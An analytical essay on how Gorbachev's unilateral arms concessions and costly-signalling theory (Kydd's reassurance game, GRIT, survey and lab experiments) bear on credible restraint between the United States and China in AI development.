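# What Gorbachev's arms concessions suggest about credible restraint in artificial intelligence

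## The Soviet concessions and the question they raise for AI

Between 1985 and 1990 the Soviet Union, under Mikhail Gorbachev, gave up military advantages it had spent decades building. It stopped testing nuclear weapons for a time, let foreign inspectors onto its territory, scrapped a whole class of missiles, left Afghanistan and announced deep cuts in its army. The United States had distrusted Soviet intentions for forty years. By 1990 much of the American leadership believed those intentions had changed, and scholars of international relations have since studied the episode as a case of one great power persuading another that it meant no harm.

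The United States and China now face a similar problem with artificial intelligence. Leaders of both countries say that AI should stay under human control, but both are racing to build more capable systems, and neither has much reason to take the other's word. If one of them decided to hold back, what would make the other believe it? The Soviet case may help answer this, though AI differs from tanks and missiles in ways that limit the comparison.

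### The security dilemma and reassurance

A state can alarm its neighbours without meaning to. Suppose a government fears attack and buys tanks. Tanks can be used to invade as well as to defend, so the government next door, which cannot be sure why they were bought, buys tanks too. The first government takes this as proof that it was right to worry, and buys more. Both end up poorer and no safer, though neither wanted a fight. The political scientist John Herz named this situation the security dilemma in 1950. The term applies only if both states are really seeking security. If one wants conquest, the other is right to arm, but it may be unable to tell which case it faces.

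Reassurance is an attempt by one state to convince another that it does not intend to exploit it. The more familiar tools of diplomacy don't address intentions. A threat ("cross this line and we will strike") changes what the other side expects to suffer, and a bargain ("we will scrap ours if you scrap yours") changes what it expects to get. Bitter enemies can threaten and trade with each other for years without changing their views of each other's intentions.

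In 1988 the Soviet leadership went from treating a large troop cut as part of a bargain to offering much the same cut as reassurance. In June Georgy Arbatov, an adviser to Gorbachev who directed the Soviet institute for the study of the United States and Canada, urged him to keep pressing for deep reductions in conventional (non-nuclear) forces in Europe, including a cut of 500,000 Soviet troops. *Reagan, Gorbachev and Bush at Governor's Island* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2008) shows from Soviet documents that Moscow still thought of this as one half of a mutual deal. By late October Gorbachev had decided to offer the reductions unilaterally, as proof that he meant to end the Cold War.

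American intelligence analysts did not expect Gorbachev's unilateral cuts. In a top secret estimate about two weeks before the announcement, they judged that Moscow would rather trade reductions with NATO, since a trade would preserve the balance of forces. They allowed that it might make some unilateral gesture "for political effect", and warned that it might reorganise its units to fight better and call that a reduction. They were wrong, but their suspicion was reasonable, because a Soviet leadership that hoped to lull the West would have had good reason to stage such a gesture. A hostile state can offer friendly words, and perform many friendly acts, just as a peaceful one can.

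### The Soviet moves

The main moves came in this order:

- August 1985, nuclear test moratorium. Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests from the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima and invited the United States to join. It declined, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.
- September 1986, Stockholm. At a 35-nation conference on military confidence-building in Europe, Soviet negotiators accepted on-site inspection of military activities on Soviet soil, with no right to refuse.
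- December 1987, INF Treaty. Gorbachev and President Ronald Reagan agreed to destroy all their countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and to let each side inspect the other.
- May 1988 to February 1989, Afghanistan. Soviet troops withdrew after nine years of war.
- 7 December 1988, United Nations speech. Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 and pull troops and tanks out of Eastern Europe, without asking for matching cuts.

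These moves differ in kind. The INF Treaty bound both sides, though Gorbachev made substantial concessions to get it. The withdrawal from Afghanistan ended a war that Moscow had its own reasons to leave. What we can learn from each move depends on how much it revealed about Soviet intentions and how much it reflected need.

The moves did not persuade everyone at once. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan called the United Nations speech "the most astounding statement of surrender in the history of ideological struggle". But President-elect George H. W. Bush, who met Gorbachev the same day, wanted a little time to review the issues, and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, later dismissed the speech as largely rhetoric. Some allies worried that the moves were reassuring the public too much. According to cables published by the National Security Archive (2018), senior Italian officials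 complained to the American envoy Paul Nitze that people who no longer felt threatened would stop supporting defence budgets.

### The AI rivalry in late 2026

Developers make an AI model by running a very large computation, called the training run, over text, images and other data. For the most capable models, the training run occupies many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Compute is the computing power used to train a model or to run it afterwards, and engineers count it in arithmetic operations or, more crudely, in chips. The training run produces the model weights, a very long list of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. Chips are expensive and fill large buildings, while a thief could carry off the weights of a leading model on a few disks, so checking a promise about compute is very different from checking a promise about weights.

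The United States and China are the two main rivals in AI. American companies lead, but their lead looks larger in chips than in models. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, recalls the shock in Silicon Valley when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone could download and which came close to the best American models. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, thinks that China's effort to build its own chips is "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report.

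The fear behind the rivalry is that one country will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on rivals at little risk to itself. With most weapons, the side that was behind has caught up. Even a small lead in AI might instead grow, because AI systems can take over more and more of the work of designing their successors. Nobody knows whether this will happen, but a government can fear it without thinking it likely. That fear makes restraint look reckless, since the rival could use the pause to win.

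Some of the consequences look very much like a security dilemma. Bessent describes the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use in cyberattacks. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) lists protective steps on both sides that the other side could easily take as hostile. Washington restricted imports of advanced Chinese robots and power equipment on cybersecurity grounds, and Bessent floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies. China's national database of software flaws reported an alleged backdoor in Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic, and the Chinese technology company Alibaba banned Claude from internal use. Xiao fears a cycle of escalation. But one or both sides may want dominance as well as safety, in which case better communication would solve less than Xiao hopes.

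### Official talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have only recently resumed talks on AI. After a meeting in May 2024, under President Joe Biden, they held no official AI dialogue for more than two years. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume them. On 20 September Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the proposal left out export controls on chips, the AI measure that hurts China most. Four days later China's Commerce Ministry announced that the two sides had held a first AI dialogue during their regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

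Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September produced a formal agreement. Under the Chinese version, carried in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the two countries would set up a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, hold the next round in November, and open a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House text is nearly identical apart from the name. The American side calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", but they are not limited to future, superhuman systems. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts saw value in working groups that might keep disputes from escalating.

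The two sides left the specifics for November. In early October, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by the Chinese state television account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), set out what that round might settle. Its writer had spoken to people involved in the negotiations. According to the commentary, the two sides would need a shared definition of a major risk and rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen when one side fails to report. It also called for a wider framework in which more countries had a voice. Bessent's list, from remarks on 10 November reproduced in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), included exchanging best practices for testing advanced models before release. Trump, though, had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

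Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. In public they still disagreed about rules. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Neither government has explained how this would work, as Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

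As late as 24 November, a note in Gilad Abiri's Caixin essay on what the US–China AI dialogue should take up next, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still listed the next round for that month. Trump and Xi expect to see each other again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

All this amounts to a dialogue, a channel for emergencies and a statement about human involvement in war. The channel could matter a great deal if an AI system does something alarming and one government has to decide whether the other ordered it. But the package is weak evidence of intentions, because a government determined to win the race could have agreed to every item and continued developing its systems.

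### Five features of a believable move

Some of the Soviet moves were harder to explain away. Five features help to account for the difference:

- Cost: what the sender loses by making the move. The loss carries information when a state with hostile aims would find it too expensive to imitate.
- Asymmetry: the sender gives up more than the receiver does.
- Irreversibility: how long and how much it would take the sender to undo the step.
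- Verifiability: how far the receiver can confirm the step, by its own means (satellites, for example) or by agreed inspection.
- Consistency with change at home: whether the sender's domestic politics are moving the same way as its foreign policy.

The list condenses scholarship on reassurance and the end of the Cold War. No Soviet or American official used it, and Gorbachev did not always act in line with it. On 3 November 1988, while preparing the United Nations speech, he told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, that if the country revealed how much it spent on arms, "all our new thinking and our new foreign policy will go to hell". He sincerely wanted to win Western trust, yet he was hiding the figures that a distrustful observer would most have wanted to see. Secrecy alone is therefore weak evidence of bad intent, including when governments keep their AI programmes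 secret today.

Either Washington or Beijing could make a concession, but the same step would mean different things coming from each. The United States has many more advanced chips, so it has more compute to give up and would lose more by doing so. A Chinese promise to stay below a level of compute that export controls already put out of reach would be weak evidence of restraint, while an offer to let outsiders inspect its training runs might be much stronger evidence. American officials would wonder whether China was presenting a chip shortage as restraint, and Chinese officials would wonder whether an American commitment could survive the next election.

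## Why a costly act can be believed when a promise is not

A dishonest government can make a promise as easily as an honest one, so a suspicious rival learns almost nothing from it. A costly signal is an act that most dishonest governments would lose too much by imitating, so it gives the rival some evidence that the government is honest.

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd worked out when costly signals can succeed and discussed Gorbachev's strategy in light of the result. His model is a mathematical game with two players, a set of choices, and a number for how much each player values each outcome.

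### Kydd's reassurance game

The players are two states, each either security-seeking or greedy. A security-seeking state prefers mutual cooperation to cheating, while a greedy state prefers to cheat whatever the other does. Each state knows its own type but can only guess the other's. Kydd defines trust as the probability, p, that a state assigns to the other being security-seeking.

The game then runs in three steps:

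1. Both states make a small choice, to cooperate or to cheat. They choose at the same moment, since in an arms rivalry either side could cheat before the other noticed.
2. Each sees what the other did and revises its trust.
3. Both make a large choice of the same kind, and the game ends.

A convenient scale sets mutual cooperation at 1 and mutual cheating at 0. The payoffs to one state are then:

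| | The other cooperates | The other cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −k |
| Cheat | L if security-seeking, H if greedy | 0 |

Here k is the damage a state suffers if it cooperates and its partner cheats, and it is the same for both types. The types differ only in what they gain by cheating a partner who cooperates. A security-seeking state gains L, which is less than 1, so it would rather cooperate, while a greedy state gains H, which is more than 1.

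It is easiest to start from the large choice at the end. Suppose a security-seeking state expects other security-seekers to cooperate and greedy states to cheat. If it cooperates, it gets 1 with probability p and −k with probability 1 − p. If it cheats, it gets L with probability p and otherwise 0. Cooperating is the better bet when

p − (1 − p)k ≥ pL, which rearranges to p ≥ k / (1 + k − L).

With k = 0.9 and L = −0.1, the threshold is 0.9 / 2, or 0.45. (A negative L describes a state that would slightly dislike exploiting a trusting partner.) A peaceful state that sees a 40% chance that its rival is peaceful will therefore cheat. If the rival is also peaceful and has the same doubts, it will cheat too, and both will lose something they wanted. The threshold rises with the damage from misplaced trust. If k were 9, as it might be for a government that feared a cheating rival would gain a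 decisive strategic advantage, the state would need to be about 89% sure that its rival was peaceful.

A small first choice can help two distrustful states build enough trust to cooperate on the large one, provided that only security-seekers would cooperate in it. If the stakes are too low, a greedy state will cooperate too and save its cheating for the large choice, and if they are too high, a frightened security-seeker won't take the risk. Yoder and Haynes (2020) call this a "Goldilocks problem" in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*. Offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about each other, think it has no practical solution because any signal safe enough to send will also be easy to fake.

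The range in which cooperation distinguishes a security-seeking state from a greedy one can be narrow. Suppose k and L are as before, H is 1.5, and trust starts at 0.2. If the first choice were as big as the second, a security-seeking state would expect to lose 0.5 by cooperating in it instead of cheating, and would gain a 20% chance of later cooperation worth 1. It will therefore cooperate if the first choice is no more than 0.2/0.5, or 40%, of the size of the second. A greedy state would lose 0.82 by faking cooperation in a full-sized first choice, and would gain a 20% chance of a betrayal worth 1.5. It will fake cooperation if the first choice is smaller than 0.3/0.82, or about 37%, of the size of the second. Cooperation therefore tells the two apart only when the first choice is between about 37% and 40% of the size of the second.

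Kydd concluded that two security-seekers can always find a suitable first step, however little they trust each other. But his result requires trustworthy states to be more willing than untrustworthy ones to run risks for mutual cooperation. The numbers above fail this condition once trust falls far enough. At a trust of 0.1, the security-seeker will risk a first choice up to 14% of the size of the second, while the greedy state will fake one up to 17%, so there is no step that only the security-seeker would take. The greedy state gains more from being trusted (1.5 against 1), so it will give up more to be trusted. In the payoffs that Yoder and Haynes use, the two gains are equal, and some workable size exists at every level of trust. Workable sizes run from 67% to 200% of the second choice when trust is one third, but only from 20% to 25% when trust is one tenth.

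So Kydd's optimism follows from his model but is somewhat fragile as advice, because two states that bitterly distrust each other have to get the size of the first step nearly right without knowing each other's payoffs. This gets harder the more a greedy state expects to gain from a later betrayal, for instance because its power is growing.

### How far one act should change an observer's mind

In the simplest version of the game, every security-seeking state takes the first step and no greedy state does, so an observer can tell them apart by that one act. Real governments are less predictable. A security-seeking state may refuse to make a concession because its generals object, and a greedy one may make it because it needs the money. The observer can still ask how many times more likely a security-seeking state is to take the step than a greedy one. This likelihood ratio measures how much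 the step should change the observer's mind.

If an observer puts the chance that a rival is security-seeking at 0.2, then out of 100 such rivals, 20 would be security-seeking and 80 greedy. If 90% of security-seeking states and 30% of greedy states would take a certain step, 18 security-seekers and 24 greedy states would take it. Seeing the rival take that step should therefore raise the observer's belief that it is security-seeking to 18/42, or 0.43, which is still short of the 0.45 needed to cooperate. If only 5% of greedy states would take the step, the number of greedy states taking it falls to 4, and the observer's belief should rise to 18/22, or 0.82.

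The likelihood ratio was 3 in the first case and 18 in the second, and this observer needs about 3.3 to cross the threshold. If 95% of security-seeking states and 90% of greedy ones would sign a joint statement of good intentions, signing it would raise the observer's belief only from 0.20 to 0.21. The agreement between Trump and Xi on human involvement in major military operations is probably similarly weak evidence.

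A very suspicious observer can rationally stay suspicious after seeing strong evidence. Someone who starts at a probability of 0.05 ends at 0.49 after seeing the step with a likelihood ratio of 18, and at 0.14 after seeing the step with a ratio of 3.

The five features of a believable move all work on this ratio, in different ways.

A costly act raises the ratio only when greedy states lose more by it than security-seeking ones. Giving up weapons suited to invasion meets this condition because a state that never planned to invade loses little by it. Burning money doesn't meet it by itself, because both types lose the same amount, and a greedy state that expects a large reward for being trusted may be more willing to do it. An act can also demand so much that few states of either type would do it. If only 20% of security-seeking states and 5% of greedy ones would make some large sacrifice,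 the ratio is 4, much lower than for the more modest step that 90% of security-seeking states would take.

A greedy state can accept an even trade because it leaves the balance of forces, and so the state's chances of successful aggression, unchanged. It has more reason to avoid giving up more than the other side does, because that makes later aggression harder. But an uneven concession also puts a security-seeking state in more danger, which limits how uneven the concession can be, just as it limits the size of the first choice.

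Irreversibility matters because the greedy state in Kydd's game is waiting for the later, larger choice. If it can undo its sacrifice before that choice arrives, it loses very little, and many greedy states would make the sacrifice. A step that takes ten years to undo prevents this when the larger choice comes within those ten years.

Verifiability concerns what the observer sees. Only 5% of greedy states would take the step described earlier, but if another 25% imitated it convincingly, the observer would see what looks like the step from 30% of them. The ratio would drop from 18 to 3 and the observer's belief from 0.82 to 0.43. Poor verification can waste a real sacrifice in this way, so an honest sender has good reason to want inspectors.

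A concession is also easier to believe when it is consistent with changes at home, which a government is less likely to have arranged for a foreign audience. Domestic choices also tend to have more payoff independence, meaning that the government's gain or loss depends less on how the rival responds.

A second step adds the most evidence when the greedy states that would fake the first would not fake the second. Suppose each of two steps is three times as likely to come from a security-seeker as from a greedy state. If greedy states decided on each step separately, the two together would raise the observer's probability that the state is a security-seeker from 0.2 to 0.69. If the same 30% of greedy states would fake both, and nearly all security-seekers who took the first would take the second, the second step would add almost nothing. Three gestures of different kinds can therefore be stronger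 evidence than ten of the same kind.

### Four kinds of cost

A signal can be costly to its sender in different ways, which affects how long the evidence lasts. James Fearon, an American political scientist, distinguished two in 1997. The sender bears a sunk cost at once, whatever it does later. With tied hands, it bears a cost only if it breaks its word. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, points out that these differ both in whether the cost falls now or later and in whether it depends on the sender's later conduct. Combining these distinctions gives four types of signal, and Quek names the other two.

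The sender bears installment costs later, whatever it does. If the United States builds a nuclear base in an allied country, construction is a sunk cost, and the yearly bill for guarding and running the base is an installment cost. The sender bears reducible costs immediately but can recover them by doing what it said it would. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantánamo. The evacuation was an immediate burden, but it would have been useful if he had carried out his threat to fight.

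These examples are about threats, which Quek and Fearon mostly study. For reassurance, a reducible cost would be like a deposit, something valuable that a state hands over and recovers by keeping its promise. Installment costs would include the expense and embarrassment of hosting foreign inspectors year after year. The sender may stop bearing these costs, a weakness that sunk costs don't have. Quek notes that a sender may need tied hands to make a promise of future installments believable.

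Most real signals mix several kinds of cost. To separate their effects, Quek ran four survey experiments in December 2017 with 1,707 American adults, each of whom took part in only one. All of them read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over a piece of territory. They then learned what the threat cost X on a scale from 0 to 10, where the cost was either 0, 2 or 10, and rated how likely X was to carry it out, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were:

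| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever happens | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | Later, whatever happens | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | Now, recoverable by keeping its word | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Low sunk, tied-hands and installment costs did not make threats more credible. Ratings fell slightly at a cost of 2, but the drop could have been due to chance. High costs did increase credibility, but the effect was weakest for installment costs, where the difference between no cost and a high cost could also have been due to chance. Quek suggests that people discount future costs. For reducible costs, credibility rose clearly with each increase in cost.

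Fearon had guessed that a half-hearted signal might backfire by revealing how little the sender was willing to give up, and the flat stretch between 0 and 2 fits this. If the same pattern holds for reassurance, a token concession may reassure no more than a friendly speech.

These results may not apply equally to signals of restraint, because participants judged whether a country would go to war, and people may treat evidence of peaceful intentions more suspiciously than evidence of warlike ones. The wording of the scenarios also had a large effect. At a cost of 0, average ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 across the four groups, a larger difference than raising the cost from 0 to 10 made in three of the four experiments. Scores are therefore safer to compare along a row of the table than down a column.

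### A laboratory test of the reassurance game

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's game itself in a laboratory at Purdue University in Indiana, where 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, played it for money in 18 sessions of 24 to 43 games each. In every game the computer paired players at random and told each one whether they had the payoffs of a security-seeker or of a greedy state ("benign" and "hostile" in the paper). Players knew only the chance that their partner was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds.

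In the second round, a security-seeker earned $1 if both players cooperated, 67 cents for cheating a cooperative partner, 33 cents if both cheated, and nothing if cheated while cooperating. A greedy player's payoffs were the same except that the top two were swapped. With these payoffs, the formula above gives a threshold of exactly one half, so the three levels of trust were below, at and above it. First-round payoffs were the same sums multiplied by 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2. Between rounds, players guessed their partner's type, earning 50 cents if right, and stated how sure they were.

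The pattern Kydd predicted appeared. Greedy players often cooperated when the first-round stakes were low but did so much less as the stakes rose, while security-seekers continued to cooperate at higher stakes than greedy players did. Security-seekers made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves in the games with the lowest stakes and nearly 85% in those with the highest. If the two types were about equally common, these figures correspond to a likelihood ratio of less than 1.5 at the lowest stakes and between 5 and 6 at the highest. Players also raised their trust more after a partner cooperated at high stakes than at low stakes. Pairs of security-seekers were most likely to end up cooperating when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

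Pairs of security-seekers cooperated less often than the model predicted. Yoder and Haynes had chosen conditions that favoured cooperation, and the model predicted that these pairs would always cooperate in the second round in 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes. The actual rate peaked at just over 40% across all levels of trust, and at 54% when trust was high. When trust was low, pairs failed to cooperate 60% to 80% of the time even when the stakes were about right.

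Fear seems to have prevented much of the possible cooperation. Security-seekers cheated in the first round in 43.4% of the cases where cooperating had the higher expected payoff, given how other people actually played. In one high-trust condition, cooperating earned an average of 91 cents and cheating earned 65. These first-round cheaters also learned less from their partners' behavior. When a partner cooperated, their trust rose by an average of 0.19, compared with 0.25 for players who had themselves cooperated, and they guessed the partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79%.

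Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism fails as a theory of what rational states must do but may describe how some people behave. That seems fair. Officials have analysts, long records of the other side's conduct, and months to think, unlike students playing anonymously for a dollar. But officials also answer to voters or rivals who will punish them for being fooled, which could easily make them more suspicious than the students were. At the least, the experiment suggests that a sender should plan for a receiver who underreacts, because a signal just strong enough to persuade a perfectly rational observer will fail to persuade many actual observers.

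### Osgood's graduated steps

Long before Kydd's model, the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a practical method for two hostile powers to de-escalate. In his 1962 book, *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, he called it "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction", or GRIT. One side announces a small conciliatory step, carries it out without waiting for a deal, and invites the other to respond however it chooses. If the other side responds, the next step can be larger.

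Osgood (1983), in *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind*, gave the method ten rules. Four protect the sender, which must keep enough nuclear weapons to retaliate and enough conventional forces to meet an attack, match the risk of each step to the response so far, and spread its steps over different fields and regions. Three are meant to draw a response. The steps must express a sincere intent to reduce tension, the sender should announce them in advance as part of a deliberate policy, and each announcement should invite reciprocation without dictating its form. The last three are meant to prove good faith. The sender carries out each step on schedule, continues for a considerable time even if the other side does not reciprocate, and makes its steps as unambiguous and easy to verify as it can.

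Several of these rules fit Kydd's logic well. Varied steps are harder to dismiss as one trick, and a sender that persists without a response makes a sacrifice that a greedy state might not. But the rules that protect the sender make its steps less convincing. Osgood defended GRIT against the charge of recklessness by saying that its risk "comes in small packages", and a greedy state can easily imitate a step that carries only a small risk. Bidgood, an American researcher on nuclear arms control, reports a related objection from the scholar Nicholas Wheeler that nothing in GRIT ensures that a partner who was trustworthy over small matters will remain so as the stakes and the temptation increase.

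Osgood relied on psychology as well as evidence. He thought that voluntarily reciprocating did more than anything else to make an opponent conciliatory, an effect that Kydd's game does not include. He also warned that threats and conciliation destroy each other's credibility when mixed. If he was right, Washington's new chip restrictions just before the Shenzhen meeting would have undercut any reassuring gesture the Americans made there.

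His favourite real-world case was the summer of 1963. On 10 June President Kennedy praised the Soviet people in a speech at American University and announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did the same. Five days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, welcomed the speech and said he had ordered production of strategic bombers to stop. Within ten days of the speech, the two governments had agreed on a hotline between their capitals. By the autumn the exchange was stalling. According to the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, whose account the Clinton St. Quarterly follows, the Soviets had begun offering initiatives of their own, West Germany was objecting, an election year was approaching, and the administration feared losing control of the process.

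Kennedy probably was not following Osgood's plan. Bidgood notes that the lists of Kennedy's papers include a copy of Osgood's book, but McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later said that he had not heard of GRIT until the 1980s and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. The episode is decent evidence that a unilateral step can start an exchange. It is weaker evidence on whether GRIT can bring two rivals to trust each other, because the exchange stopped before they faced the large choices.

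### GRIT and Gorbachev

Gorbachev went much further. In *GRIT, Gorbachev and the end of the Cold War* (1998), the international relations scholar Alan Collins asked whether Gorbachev had used a strategy of this kind and whether it helped to end the Cold War. After a critic challenged the article, Collins restated his view in *Reply* (1999) that Gorbachev had made "perhaps unconscious" use of a GRIT-type strategy in military affairs. He added that he had never offered this as a complete explanation of how the Cold War ended.

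The Soviet moves match some of Osgood's rules closely. Gorbachev kept up the test moratorium for a year and a half without an American response, and his later steps covered several fields and regions. Other moves fit the rules badly, since the INF Treaty was a negotiated exchange and the troop cuts of December 1988 were large. Osgood had advised against opening with a large, sudden concession because an opponent might read it as weakness and press harder. The troop cuts came more than three years into the process, but Senator Moynihan still saw them as a surrender.

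American leaders were slow to respond in kind. Collins describes a "clever bear syndrome", a suspicion that Soviet friendliness was a ruse, which lasted longer in the United States than in Europe. He also thinks the Reagan administration meant to take the concessions without offering any in return, because it believed its own toughness had produced them. Other scholars disputed how much GRIT explains. Richard Bitzinger asked in the subtitle of *Gorbachev and GRIT* whether arms control succeeded because of unilateral actions "or in spite of them". Jason Ralph, the critic Collins was replying to, accepted in *Security dilemmas and the end of the Cold War* (1999) that the strategy had helped end the military conflict, but objected that the Cold War had never been only about the military balance.

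The likelihood ratio can explain the pocketing that Collins describes. An American official who believed that pressure had forced Moscow to make concessions would expect a greedy Soviet Union to make much the same ones under the same pressure. For that official the ratio was close to 1, and even a major sacrifice by Moscow was a reason to keep up the pressure rather than to revise a view of Soviet aims.

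## Cost and asymmetry: what the Soviet Union gave up

Some American officials thought pressure had forced Gorbachev to make concessions. Their view implied that even a greedy Soviet Union would have lost little by making them. To test that claim, we need to know what Moscow gave up and what it could otherwise have done with it.

The cost of a step is what the sender loses by taking it, not counting what it hopes to gain by being trusted. Asymmetry is how much that loss differs from the receiver's. A step can have either feature without the other. If two countries each scrap a thousand of their newest missiles, both lose a lot, but the step is symmetrical. A country that melts down a thousand rusted tanks and asks for nothing in return is taking an entirely one-sided step, but it loses almost nothing.

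Yoder argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (2026) that a lopsided arms control agreement is better evidence of good intentions than a balanced one, but that even well-intentioned states hesitate to offer one because it leaves them more exposed. This problem is smaller for a state that has more weapons than its defence requires, since it can give up some of the surplus and still be safe. The Soviet Union was probably in that position in Europe in the 1980s.

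### The missiles destroyed under the INF Treaty

The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the INF Treaty and the United States destroyed 846, according to a history of the inspections published by the Federation of American Scientists. That is about 2.2 Soviet missiles for every American one. The gap in warheads was wider, because the main Soviet missile, the SS-20, carried three warheads and the American missiles carried one each.

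By these counts the treaty was lopsided, but other measures make it look more even. Both countries gave up the whole class of missiles, so neither kept an advantage in it. Geography also favoured Moscow, because the American missiles in Western Europe could hit Soviet territory, while the Soviet missiles threatened America's allies in Europe and Asia much more than the United States itself. A purely self-interested Soviet government could therefore have seen some benefit in giving up its missiles to remove a direct threat to its own cities.

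The treaty was still a real sacrifice, because the SS-20s were new and expensive and had given Moscow a way to frighten Western Europe. But an American observer should have concluded less from the treaty than the 1,000 extra missiles the Soviet Union gave up might suggest, because a greedy Soviet Union might have signed it too.

### The December 1988 cuts, item by item

Gorbachev (1988), in *Address at the United Nations*, promised to make the December cuts regardless of what happened in the East–West talks then under way in Vienna. The table compares each item with the forces that existed at the time. The comparisons come from two American commentaries on the speech, the Los Angeles Times' *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts* and the Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* (1988).

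| Announced cut | How much of the existing force |
|---|---|
| 500,000 troops from the armed forces as a whole, within two years | About 10% of 5.1 million |
| Six tank divisions, to leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary by 1991 and disband | More than 40% of the 14 Soviet tank divisions then in Eastern Europe |
| 50,000 troops from the same three countries | About 10% of 500,000 |
| 5,000 tanks from the same three countries | Includes tanks from divisions that would stay |
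| Assault-landing and assault-crossing units from the same three countries | Gorbachev gave no numbers |
| Across Eastern Europe and the European part of the Soviet Union: 800 combat aircraft, 8,500 artillery pieces and 10,000 tanks | Would leave the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact ahead of NATO by 2 to 1 in tanks, 2.5 to 1 in artillery and 3 to 2 in aircraft |

The cut of 500,000 troops made the headlines but was the weakest evidence on the list. About a tenth of them would come from the Soviet forces in Eastern Europe. Gorbachev said he would also cut troops in the European and Asian parts of the Soviet Union, but didn't say how many in each. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, asked whether the cut would fall on combat troops or construction brigades. It also noted that the Soviet Union was running short of young men to recruit and was already struggling to maintain an army of that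 size. After the cut, the Soviet Union would still have more than twice as many military personnel as the United States.

The tanks mattered more because, although they can be used for defense, an army needs a great many of them, well forward and ready to move, to break through a defended front and drive deep into enemy territory. A Soviet tank division had a little over 300 tanks, so the six divisions account for only about 2,000 of the 5,000. The remaining 3,000 or so would have to come from divisions that stayed, which Gorbachev said would lose a large number of tanks and become "strictly defensive". The cut would therefore change what the remaining army could do as well as its size.

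The assault units were few but probably the most revealing item. An army invading West Germany would have had to cross one river after another while the defenders blew up the bridges. Assault-landing troops could fly ahead and seize crossings before the defenders destroyed them. Assault-crossing units had the boats, ferries and portable bridges to take tanks across where no bridge survived. An army waiting behind its own border needs far fewer of these units, though it would want some for a counterattack. Soviet leaders would therefore lose little by sending them home unless they planned to invade, in which case they would lose the speed their plan depended on. The Los Angeles Times commentary called this item perhaps the most important and noted that NATO saw such forces as especially suited to attack.

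Moving these forces out of Eastern Europe also gave NATO a better chance to notice and prepare for an attack, because Moscow would first have to bring tanks and bridging equipment back from the Soviet Union. Even the Heritage Foundation, which found the cuts "encouraging but vague", conceded that the shift to a defensive posture could significantly reduce Moscow's ability to launch a surprise attack.

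### What the sceptics said at the time

Most of the American sceptics wanted to know which troops and tanks would go, though few thought the cuts were worthless. Fred Iklé, who had recently left a senior post at the Pentagon, called the numbers impressive but said that the West would gain almost nothing if Moscow got rid of only its worst-trained troops and oldest tanks. "This isn't hard evidence yet. This is a speech," he said in the Los Angeles Times' *Skeptical U.S. Aides Ponder Kremlin 'Gift' of Troop Cut*. Senator Carl Levin asked whether the troops were stationed forward or in the rear. The Heritage Foundation asked whether Moscow would retire its old T-54s and T-55s or its modern T-80s, and whether the 5,000 tanks leaving Eastern Europe would be destroyed, stored, or parked further east.

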